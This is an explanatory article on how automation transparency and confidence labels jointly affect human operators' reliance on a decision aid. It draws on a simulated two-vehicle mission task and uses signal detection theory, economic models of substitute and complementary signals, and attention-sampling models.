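# Automation transparency and automation confidence: redundant or mutually amplifying aids to operator reliance

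## What are transparency and automation confidence, and which decision do they support?

An automated decision aid analyses information about a situation and recommends an action, which a person then accepts or rejects. Such aids are used in aviation, medicine and defence. Their advice is usually good but sometimes wrong, so the operator has to decide each time whether to act on it. Designers can help by showing how the aid reached its recommendation and the outcome it predicts, which is called automation transparency. They can also show automation confidence, the aid's stated probability, in words or numbers, that a particular recommendation is correct. Both help the operator predict when the aid will be wrong. Researchers have studied each for decades, but mostly separately.

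### A mission with two vehicles

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, studied transparency and automation confidence together in a simulated military task. The operator must send one of two uninhabited vehicles to a search area. Each vehicle has three scores: its time to the destination, how easily third parties could discover it, and the fuel it would burn. Lower is better on all three. A panel shows the weight of each score for the current mission. With weights of 80%, 10% and 10%, the operator need only compare the vehicles on one score, but 45%, 45% and 10% is harder because two scores matter equally. Factors such as rain also change the scores. The map shows four of these as symbols, each marked with the score it changes, whether it raises or lowers that score, and by how much. A factor affects a vehicle only if it lies on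 that vehicle's path.

The aid, called the Recommender, does the same calculation and recommends a vehicle as Plan A. The operator has 25 seconds to accept Plan A or choose Plan B, the other vehicle, and then learns which plan was correct. The aid is right on 75% of missions, whereas participants picked the right vehicle on about 83% of practice missions without it. If the practice missions were about as hard as the later ones, operators who always accepted Plan A would do worse than they would alone.

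With low transparency, the screen shows little beyond the map and the weights. A table has taller rows for scores with larger weights, to show how much each score counted. The operator knows the aid's recommendation and goal, but cannot see the sum of the weighted scores.

With high transparency, the table now names the better and the poorer vehicle on each score, and three bar graphs show how the aid calculated the scores. Above each bar, a symbol marks any factor the aid counted, alongside the amount it added or subtracted. The resulting score appears inside the bar, and a green border marks the vehicle that scored better.

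All of the aid's wrong recommendations come from overlooking a factor, misjudging the size of its effect, or both. Operators can spot these errors by comparing the bar graphs with the map, since an overlooked factor has no symbol above its bar and a misjudged one has the wrong number. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a factor that delays a vehicle by 14 minutes but that the aid counts as 10. If the vehicle began with a 12-minute lead, the aid would calculate that it arrives two minutes ahead when it actually arrives two minutes behind, and the recommendation would be wrong if time has most of the weight in the decision. With a 30-minute lead, the same error would not change the recommendation. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft included harmless errors of this kind in 10%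 of the missions on which the advice was correct, so that operators could not do well by rejecting Plan A at the first visible error.

The operator has the raw information needed to check the aid's advice under either display. The bar graphs also show the aid's working, which the operator can compare with the map item by item instead of redoing the whole calculation. This is why Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, reserve the word "transparency" for information that accompanies a recommendation. When there is no recommendation to explain, they call the same graphs "additional information".

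The confidence cue is much smaller, a single line beside the recommendation saying that the Recommender is either "somewhat" or "highly" confident. Participants learned in training that these words meant 60% and 90%, which matched the aid's actual accuracy. In each block of 100 missions, "somewhat confident" advice was correct on 30 of 50 missions and "highly confident" advice on 45 of 50. The experimenters assigned the labels at random within those proportions, so a label did not indicate which factor the aid had missed.

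An operator who had only the label should accept Plan A in both cases, because even 60% is better than 50%. In this task, the label can therefore improve the choice only if the operator also has some evidence of their own about the mission.

### Accepting good advice and rejecting bad

Reliance here means acting on the aid's recommendation. The field's standard terms for the ways reliance goes wrong come from Parasuraman and Riley. They used "misuse" for overreliance in general, including failing to monitor a machine. Studies of decision aids use "misuse" more narrowly, for accepting incorrect advice, and "disuse" for rejecting correct advice.

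A good display should produce selective reliance, not simply more reliance or more trust. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) states that a clearer view of an unreliable aid ought to make people trust it less. To measure selective reliance, researchers sort decisions into the four cells below, shown with invented numbers for one operator over 100 missions.

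| | Operator accepts (Plan A) | Operator rejects (Plan B) |
|---|---|---|
| Advice correct (75 missions) | Hit: 66 | Miss, or disuse: 9 |
| Advice incorrect (25 missions) | False alarm, or misuse: 7 | Correct rejection: 18 |

The hit rate is the share of correct advice that the operator accepts, here 66 out of 75, or 88%. The correct rejection rate is the share of incorrect advice that the operator rejects, here 18 out of 25, or 72%. Both rates are needed to judge an operator's reliance, because someone who accepts every recommendation has a hit rate of 100% and a correct rejection rate of 0%.

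Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to perception, separates the ability to tell good advice from bad from the general inclination to say yes. It supposes that each mission leaves the operator with an impression of how sound the advice looks. Correct advice looks sounder on average, but the impressions vary and the two sets overlap. The operator accepts whenever the impression passes some cut-off. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average impression from correct advice and the average impression from incorrect advice, in standard deviations. Response bias, written c, is the distance of the cut-off from the neutral point midway between those averages. A negative c means a tendency to agree. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

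d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

H is the hit rate and F is the false alarm rate, which equals one minus the correct rejection rate. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes roughly 1. For the operator in the table, z(0.88) is 1.175 and z(0.28) is −0.583, which gives a d′ of 1.76 and a c of −0.30. This operator has a fair ability to tell correct from incorrect advice and leans somewhat towards agreement.

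Suppose this operator now receives a cue that only makes the aid seem more dependable. Acceptances of correct advice rise from 66 to 70, and acceptances of incorrect advice rise from 7 to 10. The hit rate increases to 93% and the correct rejection rate falls to 60%. Sensitivity is almost unchanged at 1.75, while c shifts to −0.62. The operator is more willing to accept advice but no better at telling correct advice from incorrect. Correct decisions still rise from 84 to 85, because three quarters of the advice is correct and accepting more of it adds more correct decisions than it removes. An experimenter who looked only at hits, or only at overall accuracy, would wrongly conclude that the cue had improved the operator's judgement.

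A different cue might raise the hits to 70 and leave the correct rejections at 18. d′ would then rise to 2.08 and c would fall to −0.46. The operator would discriminate better, but only by accepting good advice more often, and would catch no more of the aid's errors than before. Establishing that a display protects against misuse therefore requires checking the correct rejection rate as well as d′.

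These measures fully separate sensitivity from bias only if both sets of impressions follow normal curves with the same spread. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that this assumption cannot be tested with accept-or-reject data. Rates of 0% or 100% also have no finite z, so researchers have to adjust them. This matters in practice when there are few trials. A block of 100 missions contains only five on which the Recommender is "highly confident" and wrong. An operator who accepts all five has a false alarm rate of 100%, which the usual correction changes to 90%.

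The two cues should affect operators' decisions differently. A "highly confident" label gives operators a reason to agree with every recommendation that carries it, including the few wrong ones, so it should mainly affect the cut-off. The bar graphs can show that a particular recommendation rests on a mistake, so they should help operators tell correct advice from incorrect advice if they read the graphs closely, which they may not do.

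### Where transparency ends and confidence begins

Designers of transparent displays often work from the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model, or SAT, which Chen and colleagues proposed for the US Army Research Laboratory. It borrows from an older account by the engineer Mica Endsley, in which a person who is aware of a situation perceives its elements, understands what they mean together and can project what will happen next. SAT lists what an agent (here, the aid) should display to support each of these:

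- Level 1 is the agent's current state, its goals and intentions, and the action it proposes.
- Level 2 is the reasoning behind that action, with the constraints that the agent took into account.
- Level 3 is what the agent expects to happen: predicted consequences, the likelihood of success or failure, and any uncertainty about those predictions.

In the vehicle task, the low-transparency screen corresponds roughly to Level 1 and the high-transparency screen to all three levels together. The model does not require a display to include every lower level. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator short of time may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome. Most experiments have still added the levels cumulatively, so we cannot tell from comparing a "low" and a "high" display which addition made the difference.

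The definitions of transparency and confidence overlap at Level 3. Chen and colleagues include in that level the probability of success, the aid's likelihood of error and "dynamic system confidence", meaning confidence that changes with circumstances. By that definition, a confidence label is a form of transparency. *Transparent systems, opaque results* reports that a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues also treated an aid's ratings of its own accuracy as one form of transparency among several. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes a study of vehicle planning by Mercado and colleagues that included uncertainty in the Level 3 display, and a follow-up by Stowers and colleagues that instead made it a separate condition, added to the three levels.

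Tatasciore and colleagues acknowledge that transparency and confidence overlap but keep them separate, mainly because a confidence statement concerns the aid's statistical uncertainty and gives no insight into its inner workings. From "somewhat confident", an operator can learn that four in ten such recommendations are wrong, but not whether this is one of them or where to look for the error. The bar graphs can reveal the missing rain symbol but don't give the chance of an error. Tatasciore and colleagues add that people misjudge probabilities, in ways that vary with the task. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a rise from 0.95 to 0.99 looks slight, but expressed as odds, from 19:1 to 99:1, it looks like a fivefold jump. An operator can therefore understand the aid's reasoning and still misread an accurate confidence score.

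Defining transparency and automation confidence separately seems right for this subject, if only because we can't ask whether one cue replaces the other if one is defined as part of the other. The two are probably harder to separate in practice. Bar graphs that show two vehicles almost level suggest a close call, which is a reason for doubt even without a confidence label.

Confidence also differs from reliability, which is the share of all cases in which the aid's recommendation is correct. An operator who knows only that the Recommender is right 75% of the time has the same expectation on every mission. The confidence labels divide those missions into two halves, one where the advice is right 60% of the time and one where it is right 90% of the time. Reliability can inform a general policy, such as how much to check the aid over a shift, but it cannot identify which missions need more checking.

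Experimenters can vary reliability without showing any confidence information, and have done so across different versions of the vehicle task. The aid is right on 80% of missions in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025). Gegoff and colleagues gave some participants an aid with 65% reliability and others one with 90%. Their percentages are not quite comparable with those from other studies, because they counted a mission as unreliable whenever the aid displayed inaccurate information, even if it still recommended the right vehicle.

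Statements about uncertainty in the environment also differ from confidence statements, which apply directly to the aid's final recommendation. Mercado and colleagues and Stowers and colleagues gave operators messages like "it is uncertain how fog will affect the vehicle's speed". Such a message casts doubt on an input to the aid's calculation, and the operator has to work out how that doubt affects the recommendation. Fog may matter a great deal when the vehicles have similar times and time has a large weight, but not at all when one vehicle is far ahead. Several uncertain inputs can also combine in ways that are hard to follow.

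An operator deciding between Plan A and Plan B may therefore have both a view of the aid's calculation, which takes effort to check, and a rough probability that the aid is correct, which takes only a glance. Tatasciore and colleagues, whose own experiment found no overall gain in accuracy from the confidence labels, describe how having one cue might reduce or increase use of the other. If either cue alone is enough to predict the aid's errors reasonably well, operators may attend to it and neglect the other. Alternatively, a "somewhat confident" label may prompt them to examine the bar graphs on the missions where the aid is most likely to be wrong, and the graphs may then help them judge whether the doubt is justified.

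## What does it mean for two cues to be redundant or to amplify each other?

Tatasciore and colleagues use redundancy and amplification to describe how operators might use the two cues. Economists have defined similar terms that describe the cues themselves, based on how much each is worth to someone who already has the other. That worth can be calculated for a person who uses the evidence perfectly, and it sets a limit on what real operators could gain by weighing the cues together.

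### What a second signal is worth

Börgers, Hernando-Veciana and Krähmer (2010), in *When Are Signals Complements or Substitutes?*, consider a person who must choose an action without knowing the true state of the world. A signal is any evidence about that state. The person takes the action with the highest expected payoff given the evidence so far. Let V0 be the average payoff with no signal, V1 and V2 the payoffs with signal 1 or signal 2 alone, and V12 the payoff with both. The signals are substitutes if, in every decision problem,

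V1 − V0 ≥ V12 − V2

The left side is what signal 1 adds on its own, and the right side is what it adds for someone who already has signal 2. The signals are complements if the inequality runs the other way in every decision problem. Rearranging the terms gives the same condition with the signals swapped, so if signal 1 is a substitute for signal 2, then signal 2 is also a substitute for signal 1.

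Substitutes are called redundant cues here, and complements are called amplifying cues. Cues are additive when the two sides are equal. If the payoff is one point per correct decision, the right side minus the left side is also the interaction in a factorial experiment. However, an experiment measures what people achieve, while the definition assumes that they choose perfectly.

Börgers and colleagues' example of substitutes is a pair of advisers who work from the same sources and always give the same advice. Suppose that without advice the choice is a coin toss, and that each adviser is right 80% of the time. Consulting one adviser raises the share of correct choices from 50% to 80%, and consulting both leaves it at 80%.

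Their first example of complements is an enemy's encrypted messages and the code that deciphers them, each of which is worthless without the other. Their second is a weather forecast and information about the forecaster's qualifications. Knowing that the forecaster is an expert doesn't by itself help someone predict tomorrow's weather, but it helps them decide how much to rely on the forecast.

Automation confidence relates to the recommendation as the forecaster's qualifications relate to the forecast. "Highly confident" doesn't help an operator choose a vehicle unless the operator knows which vehicle the aid recommends. But the question here is how confidence relates to transparency when the operator has already seen the recommendation and wants to know whether it is right. The confidence label is informative about that by itself, because it moves the probability that the recommendation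 is right from 75% to either 60% or 90%.

Two signals can also be additive, meaning that each is worth the same with or without the other. In another of Börgers and colleagues' examples, exactly one of the two signals reveals the state on each occasion while the other is blank, so each covers the cases that the other misses.

### Why many pairs are neither

Both definitions are very demanding because their conditions must hold in every decision problem. Börgers and colleagues worked out exactly what the definitions require in the simplest case, with two possible states and signals that each have two possible outcomes and are informative on their own.

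Such signals are complements only if they show what the economists call meaning reversal, where two outcomes that would each raise the probability of a state if seen alone fail to raise it, or even lower it, when seen together. In an example they take from Dow and Gorton, two analysts follow a technology company. One learns whether the lead engineer is about to leave and found a competitor, and the other whether the engineer's technology is likely to work. The company is better off keeping the engineer if the technology is likely to work. If the technology is likely to fail, the company is better off if the engineer leaves, because it keeps its dominant position and drops a dubious project. Each analyst therefore needs the other's news to tell whether their own is good or bad.

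The condition for substitutes is that, for each state, once a person has seen the strongest evidence that either signal can give for it, the other signal adds nothing. Two advisers who always agree meet this condition, as do some less closely related pairs. Substitutes are rare in the sense that an arbitrarily small change in the probabilities is enough to break the condition. Complements are more robust, since many remain complements after any small enough change.

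Confidence and transparency probably meet neither condition. Suppose that checking the bar graphs has only two outcomes, "looks sound" and "looks wrong", and that mistakes in checking don't depend on the label. A "highly confident" label and a sound-looking graph each raise the probability that the advice is right, and together they raise it further, so neither cue reverses the other's meaning. Each cue also remains informative whatever the other shows, so they aren't substitutes.

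The forecaster example is also fragile. Börgers and colleagues show that if the forecaster's qualifications carry even slight information about the weather, the qualifications and the forecast are no longer complements in every decision. A person who is almost indifferent between two actions can gain from even a slight hint. If that person already has a strong forecast, the same hint may be too weak to change the choice, and is then worth nothing.

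### Judging one decision at a time

The computer scientists Chen and Waggoner (2017) argue in *Informational Substitutes* that a definition covering every decision is too strict, so they define substitutes and complements for a particular decision. For example, a commuter can look up the temperature and the dew point. Rain is likely when the two are close together, so the commuter needs both to decide whether to take an umbrella. For deciding how warmly to dress, either reading gives most of the useful information and the other adds little. Similarly, the share prices of two technology companies may be substitutes for a trader who wants to know how the whole sector is doing, but complements for one choosing between the two companies.

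Chen and Waggoner also allow for people who learn only part of a signal. They describe two signals that each have two components. The first components are identical, so having both is pointless. The second components are like a message and its code, so having only one is pointless. Whether the signals as a whole count as substitutes or complements then depends on which component matters slightly more to the decision, and hiding a component can reverse the answer. They therefore distinguish three grades:

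- Weak substitutes lose value as a person acquires other whole signals.
- Moderate substitutes also lose value as the person learns facts about another signal, such as whether a barometer reads above 30.
- Strong substitutes lose value even as the person learns a noisy version of another signal.

Complements have the same three grades. The strong grade matters for transparency because an operator who glances at a bar graph and misreads part of it effectively has a noisy version of what the graph shows.

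Whether two signals are redundant or amplify each other can also depend on how the decision is scored. Suppose the signals make unrelated errors, so that once the truth is known, seeing one signal doesn't help predict the other. Chen and Waggoner prove that such signals are always strong substitutes if the person has to state a probability and is scored by the logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome. They need not be substitutes under other scoring rules. In one counterexample, a person is initially 90% sure of something and can consult two sources that are each right 80% of the time. One contrary source lowers the probability to 69%, still above 50%, but two lower it to 36%, so only both together can change the person's mind.

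*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme case. A disease affects 0.1% of patients. A doctor and a machine, using independent evidence, each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. If one flags a patient and the other's result is unknown, the chance of disease is 6.5%, which may be too low to justify treatment. If both flag the patient, it is 83.1%. A source that is almost worthless alone may therefore be very valuable alongside the other. An operator with a mostly reliable aid is in a similar position, because a single weak reason for doubt does not justify rejecting its advice.

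### A calculation for the vehicle task

The following calculation is an illustration, not a finding from any study. It uses the proportions from the vehicle task, where "somewhat confident" advice was correct on 30 of 50 missions and "highly confident" advice on 45 of 50. An operator who always agrees with the advice is right on 75 of the 100 missions, with or without labels. Rejecting all the "somewhat confident" advice would lower the total to 65.

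Suppose the operator also checks each recommendation, by whatever means the display allows. The check produces a number x, which is higher when the advice looks sounder. As in signal detection theory, x follows a normal distribution with a variance of 1. Its mean is d′/2 when the advice is right and −d′/2 when it is wrong, so a larger d′ means a better check. Given whether the advice is right, x doesn't depend on the label.

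Let p be the probability that the advice is right before the check: 0.75 without a label, and 0.6 or 0.9 with one. The check multiplies the odds p/(1 − p) by e^(d′x), which is how many times likelier x is when the advice is right than when it is wrong. The operator should agree if the resulting odds are better than even, which means whenever

x > −ln(p/(1 − p)) / d′

Writing L for ln(p/(1 − p)) and Φ for the area under the standard normal curve up to a given point, the share of correct decisions is

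p Φ(d′/2 + L/d′) + (1 − p) Φ(d′/2 − L/d′)

With labels, the overall share is the average of the results for p = 0.6 and p = 0.9, since each label appears on half of the missions.

| Quality of the check (d′) | Correct without labels | Correct with labels | Gain from labels (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no check) | 75.0% | 75.0% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 75.1% | 76.4% | 1.3 |
| 1.0 | 77.7% | 80.3% | 2.6 |
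| 1.8 | 85.4% | 87.2% | 1.8 |
| 2.15 | 88.6% | 89.9% | 1.3 |
| 3.0 | 94.5% | 95.1% | 0.6 |

The gain from the labels rises until d′ is about 1, then falls. To see why, suppose the check turns up something mildly suspicious, which is twice as likely when the advice is wrong as when it is right. Without a label, the odds that the advice is right fall from 3:1 to 1.5:1, and the operator should still agree. On a "somewhat confident" mission, they fall from 1.5:1 to 0.75:1, and the operator should reject the advice. A weak check therefore changes few decisions without the label. But if the check turns up something ten times as likely when the advice is wrong, the operator should reject the advice whatever the label. A better check produces decisive evidence like this more often, so the label changes fewer decisions.

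Applied to this one decision, Börgers and colleagues' inequality makes the label and the check complements whenever d′ is above zero, because the label is worth nothing without a check. But the inequality compares having a check with having none, whereas the operator in the vehicle task can always check the advice against the map, and transparency improves that check. The cues amplify each other if transparency raises d′ from 0.5 to 1.0, which doubles the label's value. They are partly redundant if it raises d′ from 1.8 to 2.15, which reduces the gain from the label from 1.8 to 1.3 points. In Chen and Waggoner's terms, the label and the check are weak complements but neither strong complements nor strong substitutes.

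The last case applies to the vehicle task, because Tatasciore and colleagues measured an average d′ of about 1.8 with low transparency and 2.15 with high transparency. The interaction there is very small, since even perfect decision-makers would gain only about 0.4 percentage points less from the labels with high transparency than with low.

The calculation also shows which decisions the labels improve. At a d′ of 1.8, the ideal operator makes these choices:

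| | Correct advice accepted | Incorrect advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 93.5% | 61.4% |
| "Somewhat confident" missions | 87.0% | 75.0% |
| "Highly confident" missions | 98.3% | 37.4% |
| All missions with labels | 93.8% | 67.5% |

With labels, the operator catches far fewer of the errors the aid makes when highly confident, but more errors overall, because 20 of the 25 errors come with the weaker label. Within each kind of mission, d′ is still 1.8, since the label only moves the cut-off. But the hit and correct rejection rates across the whole block give a d′ of 1.99. A cue that only shifts the cut-off can therefore raise measured sensitivity if it shifts the cut-off in the right direction on each mission.

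These results assume that the two kinds of error carry equal penalties. Suppose instead that an operator loses two points for accepting wrong advice and one for rejecting correct advice. An operator with neither labels nor a check should accept everything, losing 50 points per 100 missions. With labels alone, it is now better to reject the "somewhat confident" advice, and the loss falls to 40. With a check at a d′ of 1.8, the loss is 22.3 without labels and 19.3 with them. The labels save 10 points alone but only 3 alongside the check, so by the same inequality the cues are now substitutes, even though only the penalties have changed. In work where misuse is more dangerous than disuse, confidence could be worth more alone and overlap more in value with transparency than it does in a laboratory task that counts both errors equally.

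The ideal operator also knows every probability in advance and combines them without effort, which real operators cannot do. The remaining assumption is that the label and the check are independent once the correctness of the advice is fixed. This is reasonable for the vehicle task because the experimenters assigned the labels at random. It may fail for a real aid, which would probably be least confident on close calls, because those may also be the hardest cases for the operator to check.

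### When two cues contain the same information

So far, "redundant" has described the value of cues to a perfect decision-maker. People also use the word when cues contain the same information, or when operators use one cue and ignore the other. "Amplify" often means that one cue directs attention to the other. These meanings are distinct, because any of them can apply without the others.

How much information two cues share does not depend on what the operator does with them. Amin and colleagues treat each source of evidence as a collection of small clues, and measure overlap as the share of a new source's clues that the person already has. An overlap of 0 means that everything in the new source is new to the person, and an overlap of 1 means that it only repeats what the person knows, as when a machine summarises an X-ray that an expert has just read. That summary might help a novice a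 great deal but the expert hardly at all. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) applies the same reasoning to explanations, which can only help with information that people have not already used in their decisions. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) suggests designing explanations around that unused information.

In the vehicle task, the bar graphs overlap completely with the map and the weights, since an operator who did the whole calculation perfectly would not need the graphs. The labels overlap much less with the graphs. Both are evidence about whether the advice is right, but an operator cannot work out a label from the graphs because of the random assignment.

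Overlap does no harm to an ideal decision-maker, who recognises the repetition and ignores it. Real people may count the same evidence twice, a mistake known as correlation neglect. Suppose that, unlike in the vehicle task, an aid is "somewhat confident" exactly when its graphs show the two vehicles almost level, and that such advice is right 60% of the time. Seeing this in the graphs should halve the odds that the advice is right, from 3:1 to 1.5:1, and the label then adds no information. An operator who treats the label as fresh evidence halves the odds again, to 0.75:1, and rejects advice that is more likely right than wrong. Doing so on all 50 of these missions gives 20 correct decisions, whereas using either cue alone would give 30.

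Amin and colleagues work out when this kind of mistake outweighs the benefit of the new information. In their model, a person estimates a quantity and combines all the evidence as if it were independent. The precision of a source is one divided by its variance. Let τ0 be the precision of the person's initial expectation, τH that of the person's own evidence and τA that of the new source. With an overlap of λ and T = τ0 + τH + τA, the expected squared error is

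1/T + 2λτA/T²

The first term is the expected error if the sources were independent, and the second is the penalty for overlap. If less than half of the new source is repetition, it always reduces the person's expected error. If more than half is repetition, it increases the error unless its precision exceeds (τ0 + τH)(2λ − 1). For example, if τ0 and τH are both 1 and the overlap λ is 0.67, the new source needs a precision above 0.68. If its precision is only 0.3, the expected error rises from 0.500 to 0.511. An ideal decision-maker with the same evidence would reduce it to 0.491.

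It is less clear how much people double-count in practice. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to choices between two options and adds a measure of trust, the weight that a person gives to the new source. Someone who underweights the source also underweights the repetition, so distrust partly protects against double-counting. Kong and colleagues fitted the extended model to data from people who answered multiple-choice questions alone and again after seeing a language model's answer. The participants gave the machine's evidence only about 29% of the ideal weight. They did not ignore overlap completely, although the data could not show how well they allowed for it. The estimated overlap was also low, at 0.07 for one language model and 0.13 for the other. With so little trust, the formula predicts harm only when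 the overlap is above about 0.86, even for people who ignore it entirely.

Other evidence is mixed. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) report in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* that Agarwal and colleagues could best explain radiologists' use of machine predictions by assuming that the radiologists ignored the overlap between the predictions and their own information. The same analysis suggested that the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. In their own experiment, Kovach and colleagues asked 377 people how likely it was that the person in a photograph was over 21, before and after they saw a machine's recommendation. When the recommendation was "over 21", people who had already put the probability above about 62% hardly changed their answer on average. They should have become more certain if they had treated the agreement as new evidence. But fewer than half of the participants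 individually met the test for this pattern.

All these studies are about a person's own judgement and a machine's advice, which isn't quite the same as two cues from one aid. They still suggest that underusing a second source is at least as serious a possibility as counting it twice.

### Using one cue and ignoring the other

An operator can ignore a cue even when it contains new information. Suppose that the operator in the calculation, with a d′ of 1.8, accepts all "highly confident" advice unchecked and checks only the rest. This gives 45 correct decisions on the unchecked missions and about 41 on the others, or 86.1% in total. Making full use of both cues would give 87.2%, so the shortcut leads to about one more error in 100 missions but halves the checking. It is also slightly more accurate than checking every mission without labels, which gives 85.4%.

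An operator who shows substitution in behaviour may therefore have judged, reasonably, that the extra accuracy wasn't worth the effort. The substitution doesn't show that the neglected cue was worthless or that the operator was careless. The lost accuracy comes entirely from failing to catch confident errors. This operator accepts all five of them and rejects 60% of incorrect advice overall, compared with 67.5% for the ideal user of both cues. If one of those five errors could be disastrous, using both cues would be worth the effort.

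If the operator instead ignores the labels, the result is 85.4%, the same as for an operator who never had them. The double-counting operator in the earlier example shows the reverse combination, where the cues contain exactly the same information and the operator uses both.

### Letting one cue decide where to look

The calculations so far assume that whenever the operator checks a mission, they check it equally well, with or without a label. But a label could also change how the operator spends their effort, which is the form of amplification Tatasciore and colleagues had in mind.

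Confidence labels can help much more when the operator uses them to choose which missions to check than when the operator only weighs the two cues together. Suppose an operator can closely examine only half of 100 missions, reaching a d′ of 2.15 on those, and has no evidence about the others. Without labels, the operator has to choose missions at random and makes about 44.3 correct decisions on the 50 checked missions and 37.5 on the rest, or 81.8% overall. With labels, the operator can check the "somewhat confident" missions and accept the advice on the rest without checking it, which gives about 43.2 plus 45 correct decisions, or 88.2%. The labels raise accuracy by 6.3 percentage points here, compared with 1.3 for an operator who checks every mission equally well.

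The size of this benefit depends on how scarce time and effort are. In unaided practice on the vehicle task, participants' correct decisions took an average of about 14 of the 25 seconds allowed. They probably had time to check most recommendations, but they may not have wanted to do so 200 times.

Directed attention can also look like substitution, because the same operator examines the graphs more closely on "somewhat confident" missions and less closely on "highly confident" ones. If the two changes are about equal, the total time on the graphs stays the same, even though the label changed how the operator used them on every mission.

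## How could one cue direct attention to the other, or replace it?

Engineers who studied how people watch instruments developed theories of supervisory monitoring, in which operators decide whether to look by weighing the time and effort of checking advice against the risk of missing an error. Tatasciore and colleagues drew on these theories to predict that a "somewhat confident" label would make operators study the bar graphs more closely. The same reasoning explains why an operator might read one cue and skip the other.

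### Looking when it is worth the effort

Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966), in *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, started from the fact that people can look at only one place at a time. Someone watching several dials becomes less certain about each one while looking away from it, because the reading may have changed and their memory of it fades. Senders and colleagues proposed that the observer looks again once this uncertainty passes a critical level. If several dials reach that level together, the observer can check only one at a time and may miss something important on the others.

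How often people need to look depends on their purpose. An observer must sample a needle at least twice per cycle of its fastest fluctuation to reconstruct its whole movement. But most operators only want to know whether a reading has left its acceptable range. Senders and colleagues pointed out that these operators should look whenever the probability of an unacceptable reading exceeds a threshold, which is determined by the penalty for looking and the penalty for an unacceptable reading.

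We can apply the same rule to the vehicle task. Suppose that checking a recommendation always reveals whether it is wrong, and that an operator who doesn't check accepts it. If the operator loses k by checking and m by accepting a wrong recommendation, they should check whenever the chance of an error is above k/m. The chance of an error is 40% on "somewhat confident" missions, 10% on "highly confident" ones and 25% when there is no label.

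If a wrong decision is five times as bad as a check, the threshold is 20%. An operator without labels should then check every mission, and one with labels should check only the "somewhat confident" half. At a threshold of 30%, an operator without labels should check nothing, but one with labels should still check that half. So the labels reduce checking in the first case and increase it in the second. They make no difference when the threshold is below 10%, because the operator should check every mission anyway, or above 40%, because the operator should check none.

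Neville Moray, an engineering psychologist, called a monitor who checks at the ideal rate "eutactic", one who checks too seldom complacent, and one who checks too often sceptical. Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that a missed error does not prove complacency, since even a eutactic monitor will miss some. An operator who accepts all "highly confident" advice unchecked may therefore be eutactic, if checking takes enough time or effort.

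The ideal rate of checking can be hard to determine. Gegoff and colleagues cite theorists who consider it adaptive to check a reliable aid less. But *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculated the ideal rate for a flight simulation in which one of several tasks was automated, and found it was the same however reliable the automation was. By that standard, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored inefficiently. However, they improved over time, which does not fit the usual explanation that they had become complacent.

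### The SEEV model of attention

The SEEV model, named after salience, effort, expectancy and value, predicts where people look on a display. Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *A Computational Implementation of a Human Attention Guiding Mechanism in MIDAS v5*, added it to NASA software that simulates pilots and other operators. They give the probability of attending to an area as

P = s·S − ef·EF + ex·EX + v·V

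The capital letters describe the area, and the small letters are the weights that each property has in guiding attention:

- Salience (S) is how strongly an event there catches the eye. A flashing alert scores highest.
- Effort (EF) is the work of moving attention to the area. The software calculates it from the angle between the area and the point where the person is already looking.
- Expectancy (EX) is how often something new happens there.
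- Value (V) is how much the information matters to the person's tasks. In one example, avoiding a collision has an importance of 0.8 and holding speed and heading 0.2. The front window has a relevance of 0.6 to the first task and 0.1 to the second, so its value is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.5.

If two missions differ only in the confidence label, their bar graphs are equally salient and equally far away, and a correct decision is worth the same. If we take expectancy to mean the chance of finding an error that makes the advice wrong, it is the only factor that differs, at 0.4 on the "somewhat confident" mission and 0.1 on the "highly confident" one.

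If salience is 0, effort is 0.2, value is 0.5 and every weight is 1, the graphs score 0.7 on the "somewhat confident" mission and 0.4 on the other, so the first score is 75% higher. If the weight on expectancy is halved, the scores are 0.5 and 0.35, and the first is 43% higher. SEEV therefore predicts that the weaker label will draw more attention to the graphs, but how much more depends on a weight that someone has to choose or estimate. Gore and colleagues have the analyst rate expectancy as none, low, moderate or high, so that value also depends on judgement.

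SEEV predicts visual scanning well. When Wickens, Sebok and colleagues compared its predictions with where pilots looked in a realistic 747 cockpit, the correlation was 0.85. But pilots keep returning to the same instruments, whereas an operator in the vehicle task has 25 seconds to judge one recommendation. In that task, what the operator does after looking at the graphs matters more than whether they look at them. Gore and colleagues' version of SEEV defines effort only by visual angle, but most of the effort in checking a bar graph is mental. An operator can look straight at a bar without noticing that a rain symbol is missing above it.

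The SEEV formula also adds expectancy and value, whereas the threshold rule in effect multiplies the chance of an error by its severity. Higher stakes therefore make the graphs more attractive by the same amount on both missions in SEEV, but under the threshold rule they raise the benefit of checking four times as much on the "somewhat confident" mission, where an error is four times as likely.

### From a low-confidence label to a visible error

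Suppose the Recommender advises sending vehicle 1 because it should arrive six minutes before vehicle 2, on a mission where time has 80% of the weight. The Recommender has not accounted for a storm that will delay vehicle 1 by nine minutes. The label reads "somewhat confident", so the operator decides to check the recommendation. The map shows a storm on vehicle 1's path, but there is no storm symbol above that vehicle's bar. The operator adds the nine minutes, sees that vehicle 2 will arrive first, and chooses Plan B.

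The two cues could amplify each other, with the label prompting the operator to check and the graph making the check more likely to succeed. With low transparency, the same label might prompt just as much effort, but the operator would have to redo the calculation from the map in the time left.

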